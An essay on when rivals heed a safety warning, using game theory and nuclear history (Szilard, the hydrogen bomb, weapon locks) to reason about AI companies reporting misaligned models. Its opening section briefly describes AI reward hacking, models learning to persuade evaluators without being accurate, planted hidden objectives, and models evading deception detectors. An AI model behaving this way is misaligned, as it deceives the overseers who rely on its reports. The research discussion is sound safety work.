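# Historical cases of rivals acting on one party's safety warning, and what they imply for AI misalignment findings

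## What it takes for a rival to believe a warning and act on it

Laboratories, companies and states sometimes warn their competitors that a technology they share is dangerous. Physicists did this in 1939 over nuclear fission, biologists in the 1970s over recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), and the heads of several AI companies in 2026 over AI. A warning here is a statement by one party, meant to change what others do, that a technology it and its rivals use or are building is dangerous. A rival is a laboratory, company or state that gains if the party giving the warning falls behind, so it may have a reason to ignore the warning. If a frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most capable models of the day, finds that its newest model is misaligned and tells its competitors, why should they stop?

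*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as aligned if it pursues the objectives its developers intend, and misaligned if it pursues others. Misalignment can arise unintentionally because developers train a model largely by rewarding some outputs over others, and the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making them more accurate. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. The agent appeared aligned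 until they moved the coin, when it ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

Because behaviour can mislead in this way, some researchers use interpretability, which means trying to work out what a model represents or aims at from its internal workings. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted hidden objectives in two language models, one of them to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then searched the models' internal activity for patterns that a panel of reference models did not share. The pattern tied to the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, but the researchers already knew there was something to find. A model that has learned to hide its aims is harder to check. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), detectors of false statements work reasonably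 well until the deception is sophisticated or the model's training teaches it to evade them. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties that could let an AI escape control, all on systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and judged that none gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. So if a company announces that a model is misaligned, its competitors may not be able to check the claim easily.

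A competitor will stop in response to a warning only if it believes the warning, expects the danger to affect it too, and judges that stopping would remove enough of the danger to justify what it gives up. It can believe the warning without expecting to be affected. For example, it may fully accept that another company's model is misaligned but conclude that the other company trained the model badly, which is good news for the competitor.

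### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it, whether true or false, does not directly change anyone's payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when such talk is worth listening to with the case of Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. Suppose Sally would be happy in a demanding job only if she is able, and in an undemanding one only if she is not. Then she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed the intermediate case in 1982. If Sally would like to exaggerate, but only somewhat, her word still conveys some information, though less the further her interests are from the employer's.

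A company gains when its rivals pause, whether or not the danger it warns them about is real, so they have reason to doubt the warning. Critics of an AI slowdown have already raised this suspicion. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites the charge that government intervention could mainly protect the firms that are already ahead. But a company that reports a fault in its own model also hurts itself, because customers and regulators hear the report too. This makes its warning a little more credible than one that does it no harm. How much more depends on whether the damage outweighs what the company would gain if everyone else paused.

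The standard remedy is a costly signal, an act that would be too burdensome if the warning were insincere. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who in the 1970s studied how people reveal private information through the burdens they are willing to take on. An able worker might get more schooling than a less able one would be willing to, so employers can infer something about ability from schooling even if it teaches nothing useful. A burdensome act does not work as a signal if a bluffer would take it on just as readily.

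Political scientists took up the idea because states have the same problem with threats and promises. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make themselves credible. They can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or they can tie their hands by ensuring that audiences at home will punish them if they back down. An AI company sinks a cost when it halts its own training run, and ties its hands when it publicly commits to a halt with a penalty for breaking the commitment. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends such pledges to AI policymakers and notes that the penalty for breaking one may be political, reputational or monetary.

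Some evidence suggests that people respond to such signals as the theory predicts. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types to Fearon's pair and reports experiments in which all four improved credibility when the costs were high. Still, some reason for doubt remains. In a model by the economist Kartik, where senders face a penalty for misrepresenting what they know, the size of the penalty affects how much a message reveals, but some exaggeration persists however large it is. Evidence that a rival can reproduce in its own laboratory also makes a warning more credible, because a false claim would soon be exposed and few companies would risk making one.

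### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much turns on this. Say that a rival starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. The company giving the warning would do so with probability 0.9 if the danger were real. Because it gains when rivals pause, it would also do so with probability 0.6 if the danger were not. The rival's belief after hearing the warning follows from Bayes' rule:

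P(danger | warning) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

In 1,000 hypothetical situations of this kind, the danger is real in 100, and 90 of those produce a warning. Of the other 900, 540 also produce a warning. The rival hears 630 warnings, of which 90 are true, so hearing one raises the chance that the danger is real only from 10% to about 14%.

Now suppose that giving a false warning hurts the company, so when there is no danger it warns with probability 0.05 instead of 0.6. False alarms fall from 540 to 45. The rival hears 135 warnings, 90 of them true, so its belief that a warning is true rises to 67%, even though the danger is the same and the warning could be worded the same way.

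Suppose next that the rival would lose 100 if it carried on and the danger was real, and would lose 30 by pausing, which removes the danger entirely. If the company gave up little to issue the warning, the rival expects to lose about 14 by carrying on, so it does. If the company gave up a lot, that expected loss rises to 67 and the rival pauses. The rival pauses only if it thinks the danger is more than 30% likely to be real, and a warning can persuade it of that only if the company would give a false warning less than about 23% of the time.

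The example so far assumes that the rival's pause prevents the whole loss, which is rarely true when several companies are creating the same danger. Suppose its pause prevents only 40% of the loss because the others keep going. The expected gain from pausing is then 0.67 × 100 × 0.4, or about 27, which is less than the 30 it would lose by pausing. The rival therefore keeps going, even though it believes the warning and expects to suffer from the danger. To pause alone, it would have to be more than 75% confident in the warning, which would require the company's rate of false warnings to fall below about 3%.

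### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

If two rivals in this position are each 67% sure of the danger, and each can avert 40% of the loss by pausing, then pausing together averts 80% of it. Each then avoids an expected loss of 53 and gives up 30, so each is better off by 23. But a rival deciding alone would give up 30 to avoid an expected loss of 27, whatever the other does, so neither pauses. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off than they need be. Its best-known form is the prisoner's dilemma, in which carrying on is each side's best move regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that both stop.

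The problem is different if any one company can set off the disaster, because one pause then achieves little until the others join in. Suppose the numbers change slightly, so that the first pause still averts 40% of the loss but the second averts a further 50%. The table gives each rival's expected loss, including the cost of its own pause.

| What the two companies do | Second pause averts 40% | Second pause averts 50% |
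|---|---|---|
| Both carry on | 67 | 67 |
| This rival pauses alone | 70 | 70 |
| Only the other company pauses | 40 | 40 |
| Both pause | 43 | 37 |

Only the bottom row differs. On the left, a rival whose competitor has paused does better to carry on (40 against 43). On the right, it does better to pause too (37 against 40). With the right-hand numbers, each side wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where everybody pauses and one where nobody does. The parties stay in the worse one because they doubt each other.

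It is disputed whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the question to one inequality. Let A be the value to a country of reaching human-level general AI first, B the value of coming second, and x the chance (below one half) that a cautious country still beats a hasty one. A country then gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from haste against a cautious opponent. If that gain exceeds c, the harm that haste causes both countries, they face a prisoner's dilemma; if c is larger, they face an assurance game. With a first-place premium of 100 and x at 0.3, the threshold is a shared harm of 20. The model assumes that one hasty country is enough to cause the full harm to both, so they avoid it only if both pause. This assumption favours the assurance game, and someone who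 thinks each company mostly endangers itself would reject it.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to count as a trust dilemma. A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how dangerous the race has to be. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster, the race becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of disaster passes W / (W + D). That threshold is 10% for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% for someone who thinks the two are equal. One reader replied that the people in charge may value winning far more than the post supposes, since for them it could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If so, their threshold is higher, and the same warning is less likely to change what they do.

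In all of these models, the parties respond to the danger as they see it, so a warning can change which game a rival is in as well as move it within a game. With the right-hand numbers in the table, two rivals who put the danger between 33% and 60% are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 60% and 75% they are in an assurance game, and above 75% each would pause even if the other did not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same sequence for states, using a model in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, its formulas imply that both race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of victory. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, each state's choice depends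 on whether it trusts the other to pause.

This kind of trust needs verification, meaning any way for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreed restraint. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities) are both stable. In one of their examples, a leading firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival races regardless, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore races, even though slowing down would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5%. If the rival would slow down in response, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety. But when firms can hide their progress until they release a model, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds, and at these levels of risk pacing may hold only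 if that delay is short.

Repeated dealings don't solve this problem either because, as Abraham and colleagues observe, threatening to speed up in response doesn't deter anyone who can cheat undetected. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so entangled, and often so alike, that checking for cheating would require inspectors to look into a state's military and economic secrets. A rival that might have accepted a pause at 30 must also weigh the harm of giving inspectors that access.

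## Physicists' warnings about the atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1955

The first people to ask their rivals for restraint over nuclear fission wanted other laboratories to stop publishing. They didn't need inspectors to verify this, because anyone could check by reading the journals. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible.

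Szilard had worried about the dangers of a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts how Szilard patented chain reactions and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he had patented the idea to make money.

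### Szilard's request to Paris, 1939

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie (who then signed himself Joliot), whose team in Paris was also studying fission. Szilard clearly warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments, but he asked for almost nothing. He wrote that physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back papers, and that he would cable if they decided to. He called the letter "merely a precaution". Szilard had also suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy.

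The French waited some weeks for the cable. When none came, they reported in *Nature* in March that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

By 31 March, when Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a definite proposal, the Americans were already putting their own claim to the discovery at risk, which made their request more credible. The plan also removed much of the sacrifice for physicists, who would still send papers to journals to record who had been first. The journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promptly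 offered support. A competing group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and even Niels Bohr, who doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, agreed to take part.

Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had reported the Carnegie group's neutrons in February. Szilard pointed out that those neutrons were a different, harmless kind that appear some seconds after fission. Joliot answered that he still favoured publishing. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and in Germany three physicists wrote to the authorities in two letters. These approaches to governments were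 what Szilard had hoped to prevent, and his failed request for silence did not cause them.

Joliot explained his decision in a letter of 19 April. He accepted the principle of an agreement, but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question, and newspapers and journals were already explaining how much energy fission might release. He said these were his only reasons, but his colleagues later remembered others. They thought a bomb was many years away and industrial nuclear power much closer, and they feared losing the money to develop nuclear power if someone else published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. Memories collected decades later can be unreliable, but these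 help explain why Joliot kept to his decision after Szilard corrected the mistake about the Carnegie neutrons.

Joliot's own team had made the key measurement, so his evidence was as good as anyone's. But he doubted that the danger was close. He also doubted that other groups would withhold their results, the kind of doubt that can prevent cooperation in an assurance game. Szilard thought the Americans could break the deadlock by withholding their results even if Joliot published. He argued that Joliot "would have to come around", because they could read his results and he could not read theirs. This was never tested, because the decision was up to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist who did not know how many other laboratories had agreed to secrecy. After some days he concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group published.

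### Voluntary secrecy and the missing papers, 1940–1942

Szilard kept trying to limit publication. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. He persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis, and he stopped a Princeton physicist from publishing a way to produce the element later named plutonium, partly by implying that an official secrecy scheme already existed. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists, whose careers depended on publishing. The government committee responsible for uranium did nothing about secrecy, though an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

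They did so that summer. In June two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed towards plutonium, without noticing its relevance to fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard, had just become chairman of a uranium subcommittee at the National Research Council. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group cleared the harmless papers for publication and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. It promised that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, without government involvement.

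Breit's terms were much like those Joliot had refused, but Germany was now overrunning France. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Breit's task was also easier than Szilard's, because he needed agreement from editors in one country, while Szilard had needed it from competitors in several.

The secrecy probably mattered. Fermi's measurements had shown that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, and gave way only when Pegram asked too. German physicists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Publication would also have helped the British, who thought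 carbon unpromising too. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists attempted nothing similar until the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments.

But the lack of publications was itself a clue that secret work was under way. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. Flerov then went into military service, where, according to *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he used his spare moments to follow foreign research on uranium. He noticed that the once regular articles on the subject had disappeared, and concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries must be trying to build a bomb. He wrote to his former superior, Igor Kurchatov, got no answer, and in April 1942 wrote to Stalin. Kurchatov's biographer Igor Golovin similarly believed that the lack of any American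 response to the 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books quotes his account from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

Flerov was right, but his letter may have changed little. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether Stalin ever saw it, and Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British bomb project, doubted in The New York Review of Books (1995) that the letter alone would have made a difference. Moscow had much better evidence from a spy in London, who in October 1941 had supplied a secret British report that judged a bomb feasible. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that nothing followed at first because the German army was approaching Moscow and the secret police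 chief, Lavrentiy Beria, thought the information might be a trap. Stalin ordered a small uranium project in September 1942, after hearing from another source about German work, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

Flerov could draw his conclusion because the papers on one subject had stopped abruptly. Szilard had reasoned the same way about Germany. In April 1940 he drafted a new appeal to Joliot, citing reports that the Germans were preventing publication on uranium and working on it in secret. But Soviet physicists would have learned much more if everything had been published. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), which urged the commissar to begin military work on atomic energy, relied on research papers that had mostly appeared abroad. By stopping publication, the Americans kept later results from such readers but also hinted that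 the subject was important.

### Bohr's appeal, 1944

Bohr had gone along with Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939, but by 1944 he was asking for disclosure. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and become an adviser to the Manhattan Project, the Allied effort to build the bomb. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, before the weapon was ready and without explaining how to build it. He thought Soviet scientists would eventually build one anyway. He also thought Stalin might take an offer to discuss international control as sincere if he heard about the project early, but would see it as an attempt to keep the Allies' advantage if he heard only once they had a bomb to threaten him with.

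Churchill met Bohr in May 1944 and dismissed the idea. Roosevelt received him in August and seemed sympathetic. But in September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and signed a note rejecting any disclosure. They also ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Churchill regarded the bomb as an Anglo-American asset and saw no reason to tell Stalin about it. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had also invited Bohr to move to Moscow, which added to the suspicion even though Bohr had shown the British the letter. Churchill distrusted Bohr as well as his proposal, much like the British physicists who had suspected Szilard of wanting money.

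The Soviet Union already knew much of the secret. Besides the British report, it was receiving details of the American work from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Telling Stalin that the project existed would therefore have revealed little, but it would have given him credible evidence that his allies were willing to give up an advantage they thought they had.

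It is hard to know whether Stalin would have responded. When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy after the war, he strongly suspected a plan to make the American monopoly permanent. Peierls, reviewing a book by Holloway, thought Stalin would have rejected every version of the plan. This counts only partly against Bohr, because the Americans had already used the bomb by then, and his whole argument was for speaking before they did.

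### The hydrogen bomb report, October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Holloway (1996), in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, explains that the Americans had set up a long-range detection system only just in time, and that the test might otherwise have remained secret. News of the test strengthened the case in Washington for a hydrogen bomb, or superbomb, which would draw energy from fusing light nuclei and could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

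The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, about the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present at the meeting in late October opposed an all-out effort to build it. Unlike the physicists who had turned down Szilard in 1935, they expected the weapon to work, and they gave such an effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

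They disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviet Union. In one annex, Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, which they thought might become a weapon of genocide, and that giving it up could set an example. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, this majority argued, American work on the weapon would not have deterred it, and America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

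Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex condemning the weapon as evil in any light. They wanted the president to say publicly that it was wrong to begin developing it, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspections. Unlike the majority's proposal, which did not depend on what the other side did, theirs was close to an assurance game with verification.

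None of this warned Soviet leaders, because the report was secret advice to the American government. Supporters of the bomb won the argument by saying that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. On 31 January 1950 President Truman publicly announced that work would continue on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the "so-called hydrogen or super-bomb" (*The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, History Today). Within four days, the committee running the Soviet atomic programme met to discuss its own hydrogen bomb, according to *The Race Accelerates* (Goncharov, 1996). On 26 February the Soviet government ordered its scientists to develop two designs.

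The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme began before Truman's decision. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* dates the first government orders to June 1948, after Fuchs had handed over material on American research. Truman's decision made the Soviet work more urgent.

### Sakharov and York on American restraint

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, thought that restraint by Truman would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do, and that they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness and continued regardless. The 1948 orders support this view, as does Beria's suspicion of a genuine British report in 1941. Sakharov said in 1988 that he and his colleagues had believed their work was necessary to achieve a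 balance in the world. American restraint might have weakened that motive, but the physicists did not decide whether to build the bomb.

York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, had answered this kind of objection in the 1970s. He thought restraint carried little risk even if the Soviet leaders did not reciprocate. The United States could detect a Soviet test and then begin its own programme. In the meantime it would have a large stock of atomic bombs, including, from 1952, a design with a yield of about half a megaton. He sketched two alternative histories starting from January 1950 and concluded that even in the worst plausible one, the United States would not have fallen dangerously behind.

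The Americans knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until its first test in August 1953, so they would have had no earlier signal to restart their own. They had taken 33 months from Truman's announcement to their first large hydrogen explosion, in November 1952. As a rough estimate, a programme begun in August 1953 at the same pace would have reached that point in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union tested its first fully developed hydrogen bomb. A country with a large atomic arsenal could tolerate a six-month gap, but the gap would have been much less tolerable if a single Soviet lead could have decided a war.

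This estimate may be too hard on York, because it assumes that Soviet scientists would have moved just as fast without American tests. Goncharov, who worked at the main Soviet weapons laboratory, says that they were short of promising ideas when the United States set off a very large explosion on 1 March 1954. Reports of it convinced them that the Americans had found an effective design. They had already ruled out the alternatives they knew of, so they could tell roughly where to look, and they worked out the principle that March and April. If the Americans had never tested, Soviet scientists would have had to keep searching without knowing that an effective design existed. Sakharov could therefore be right about what Stalin and Beria wanted but still underestimate how long they would have taken to get it.

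### When a warning shows that something works

A public statement can alert a rival just as a weapons test can. In October 1945 the physicist Mark Oliphant said publicly in Birmingham that it was now possible to build a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those dropped on Japan. Within a week Beria had ordered an agent to ask Bohr about it. Bohr told the agent in Copenhagen that he did not believe in such a weapon, but this did not reassure the men running the Soviet project. Even a false report can raise a rival's interest. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* notes that Werner Heisenberg attributed growing German official interest in nuclear physics to news, around the outbreak of war, that the American military was paying for atomic research. The military was not yet funding work on a bomb.

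Physicists' warnings were more convincing when they were precise, but precision also made them more useful to a rival than a vague warning like Szilard's first letter, which gave a rival little reason to act. The problem was acute because these weapons were dangerous only if they worked. Evidence of the danger was therefore also evidence that a chain reaction or a hydrogen bomb was possible, which a rival needed to know before spending money on one. The public declaration that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have carried some risk of helping a rival in this way, though by 1949 Fuchs had left little for it to reveal.

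## American nuclear weapon locks offered to rival states, 1961–2007

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, so an American warning about them could no longer reveal to Moscow that such bombs worked. President Kennedy's advisers worried that someone might use a nuclear weapon without permission from the country's leaders. American engineers were building a lock to prevent this, and the administration came to think that Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had one too.

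The lock is a permissive action link, or PAL, a coded device that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Soldiers may guard the weapon, move it or load it onto an aircraft, but they cannot arm it until a higher authority sends the code. PALs therefore protect against unauthorised use by thieves, rogue officers or allies. They do little to protect against fires and plane crashes, for which weapons have separate safety devices, and they cannot stop a leader who controls the codes from ordering an attack.

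### From a simple code to a weapon that disables itself

The earliest devices were three-digit combination locks. Some later ones had four digits, and commanders could give two people half the code each so that neither could open the lock alone. The first electrically operated versions also took a short code. Over the following decades, the codes grew to six digits and then twelve, and commanders became able to unlock chosen groups of weapons with a single message.

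Someone who stole a weapon with a four-digit lock could try all 10,000 codes in about 28 hours, at one every ten seconds. Later locks therefore limit the number of tries. With ten tries, the thief would have one chance in 1,000 of guessing a four-digit code, and one in 100 billion of guessing a twelve-digit one. Designers also worried that an expert might bypass the lock, so they built it into the weapon. Too many wrong codes, or an attempt to tamper with the lock, would then disable the weapon until the factory repaired it.

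These improvements made the locks harder to share. A sentence in a newspaper is enough to convey the idea of a coded lock, and a country with competent engineers can then build its own. But explaining how a later lock protects itself might require revealing a good deal about the weapon around it.

### American weapons in allied hands

The Americans built PALs because they were worried about the weapons they had stationed with their NATO allies, not with the Soviet Union in mind. According to a transcript from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, the committee became interested in 1960, when it asked two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into the idea. Some of its members toured NATO bases late that year. At one airfield the visitors found a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, guarded by a single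 18-year-old American sentry. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The committee recommended electronic locks (PALs), but the Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted. They argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier for use, and they cared more about readiness. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies while his staff studied the problem. In June 1962 he ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe under a crash programme, which the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) credits to his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The White House (1962) also ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to study more advanced locks urgently.

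The military eventually saw an advantage in the locks. Commanders could spread locked weapons over many sites in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, without giving up control of them.

The United States had only begun to install PALs on its own weapons when it recommended them to others, and the work took years. Some were in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the American missiles in Turkey had none. Kennedy ordered the commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without presidential permission. In 1974, during an armed dispute between two NATO members, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller battlefield weapons still had no PALs.

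### Telling Moscow

An article in the American press made the locks public in 1961. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed them in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. The subject came up again in 1963 at a meeting in Chicago and at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings between scientists from both blocs. The Soviet Union could learn from these disclosures what the locks were for and build its own, without a treaty or a delivery of equipment.

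The main argument for telling Moscow about the locks was the danger of an unauthorised launch. A Soviet officer acting without orders could fire a missile at an American city and kill people there, and Washington might retaliate before learning that Soviet leaders had not approved the launch. The Cuban crisis had made this easier to imagine. Locks on Soviet weapons would protect Americans from such a launch almost as well as they protected Russians.

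Some worried, however, that locks would make the Soviet arsenal more dangerous. A government that fears losing control of its weapons may store the warheads away from the missiles. If locks removed that fear, it might put the two together and keep more of them on alert, ready to fire within minutes. The worry was reasonable, since American generals had come to like PALs partly because PALs let them disperse more weapons in a crisis. Helping the Soviet Union secure its nuclear weapons would also hurt an administration politically at home, because the administration would seem to be giving away secrets, whatever it had actually disclosed.

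Speaking publicly reduced that drawback, because McNaughton could present the locks as evidence of American responsibility and leave Soviet officials to draw their own conclusions. Those officials may also have welcomed the news that American weapons in Europe would have coded locks, since it suggested that West German pilots could not use them on their own. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of the negotiations that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, shows that the Soviet Union badly wanted to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons.

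Soviet officials had some reason to believe what they heard. The United States was spending money on locks for its own weapons, against the initial wishes of its own commanders, and was unlikely to do so unless it thought the danger was real. A suspicious Soviet general might still have wondered whether the Americans hoped to slow Soviet missile launches in a war. But he knew far more than the Americans did about whether Soviet officers might fire a weapon without orders, so he could judge that risk for himself.

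The Soviet Union was less forthcoming about its own precautions. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, it never tried to explain to the United States how it controlled its nuclear forces, although its procedures put great weight on waiting for proof of an attack. Podvig doubts that the Americans would have believed an explanation. They were sceptical when the Soviet Union declared in 1982 that it would not use nuclear weapons first, and they had seen its missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain the ability to strike first.

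### Whether the Soviet locks came from American advice

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this disclosure and three later cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He treats it as a success because the United States shared a simple idea and the Soviet Union adopted it. The timing fits his account, since the Soviet locks came after McNaughton's speech. Podvig says that early Soviet weapons had no blocking devices like PALs and that the Soviet Union added them much later. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) dates electronic locks on long-range missiles to the second half of the 1960s and on shorter-range tactical weapons to the early or middle 1970s.

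But it also followed the Cuban crisis, which had frightened Soviet leaders too. Nikita Khrushchev had considered putting the Soviet forces in Cuba, including some missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, under Fidel Castro's command, but decided against it. Then, at the height of the crisis, Castro urged him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American troops invaded the island.

The Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliev, was also a worry. In September 1962 the defence minister had a written order drafted that would have let Pliev use tactical nuclear missiles against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, but never signed it. During the crisis the minister twice forbade Pliev to use any nuclear weapon without permission. Pliev nevertheless asked on 26 October for approval to move warheads closer to their missiles and, it appears, to prepare the tactical missiles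 for launch. Moscow refused at once. Kramer notes that the weapons in Cuba had no locks or other technical safeguards that would have stopped Pliev if he had disobeyed and his men had gone along with him.

After that, Khrushchev and his colleagues didn't need McNaughton to explain the danger. His speech came only eight weeks after Castro's message, so we can't tell from the dates which of the two led to the locks. The crisis was a much more vivid warning, and it came from the Soviet Union's own forces and ally.

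Moscow also had older reasons for keeping nuclear weapons under political control. Podvig writes that control was centralised from the start, at first because the early weapons needed specialists to assemble them. For about a decade the industry that built the weapons also stored them, and released them to the armed forces only when necessary. In 1958 a separate directorate of the defence ministry took custody of them. Its troops kept the warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, which made it difficult for an officer to start a nuclear war on his own.

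That arrangement became harder to maintain in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began putting long-range missiles in underground silos. The directorate's men installed the warhead and handed the armed missile to its crew, so physical distance no longer protected the weapon and it needed another safeguard. In the same years, a government commission chose a strategy of riding out an attack before retaliating, and engineers redesigned the command system to suit it. They aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic asteroid collision.

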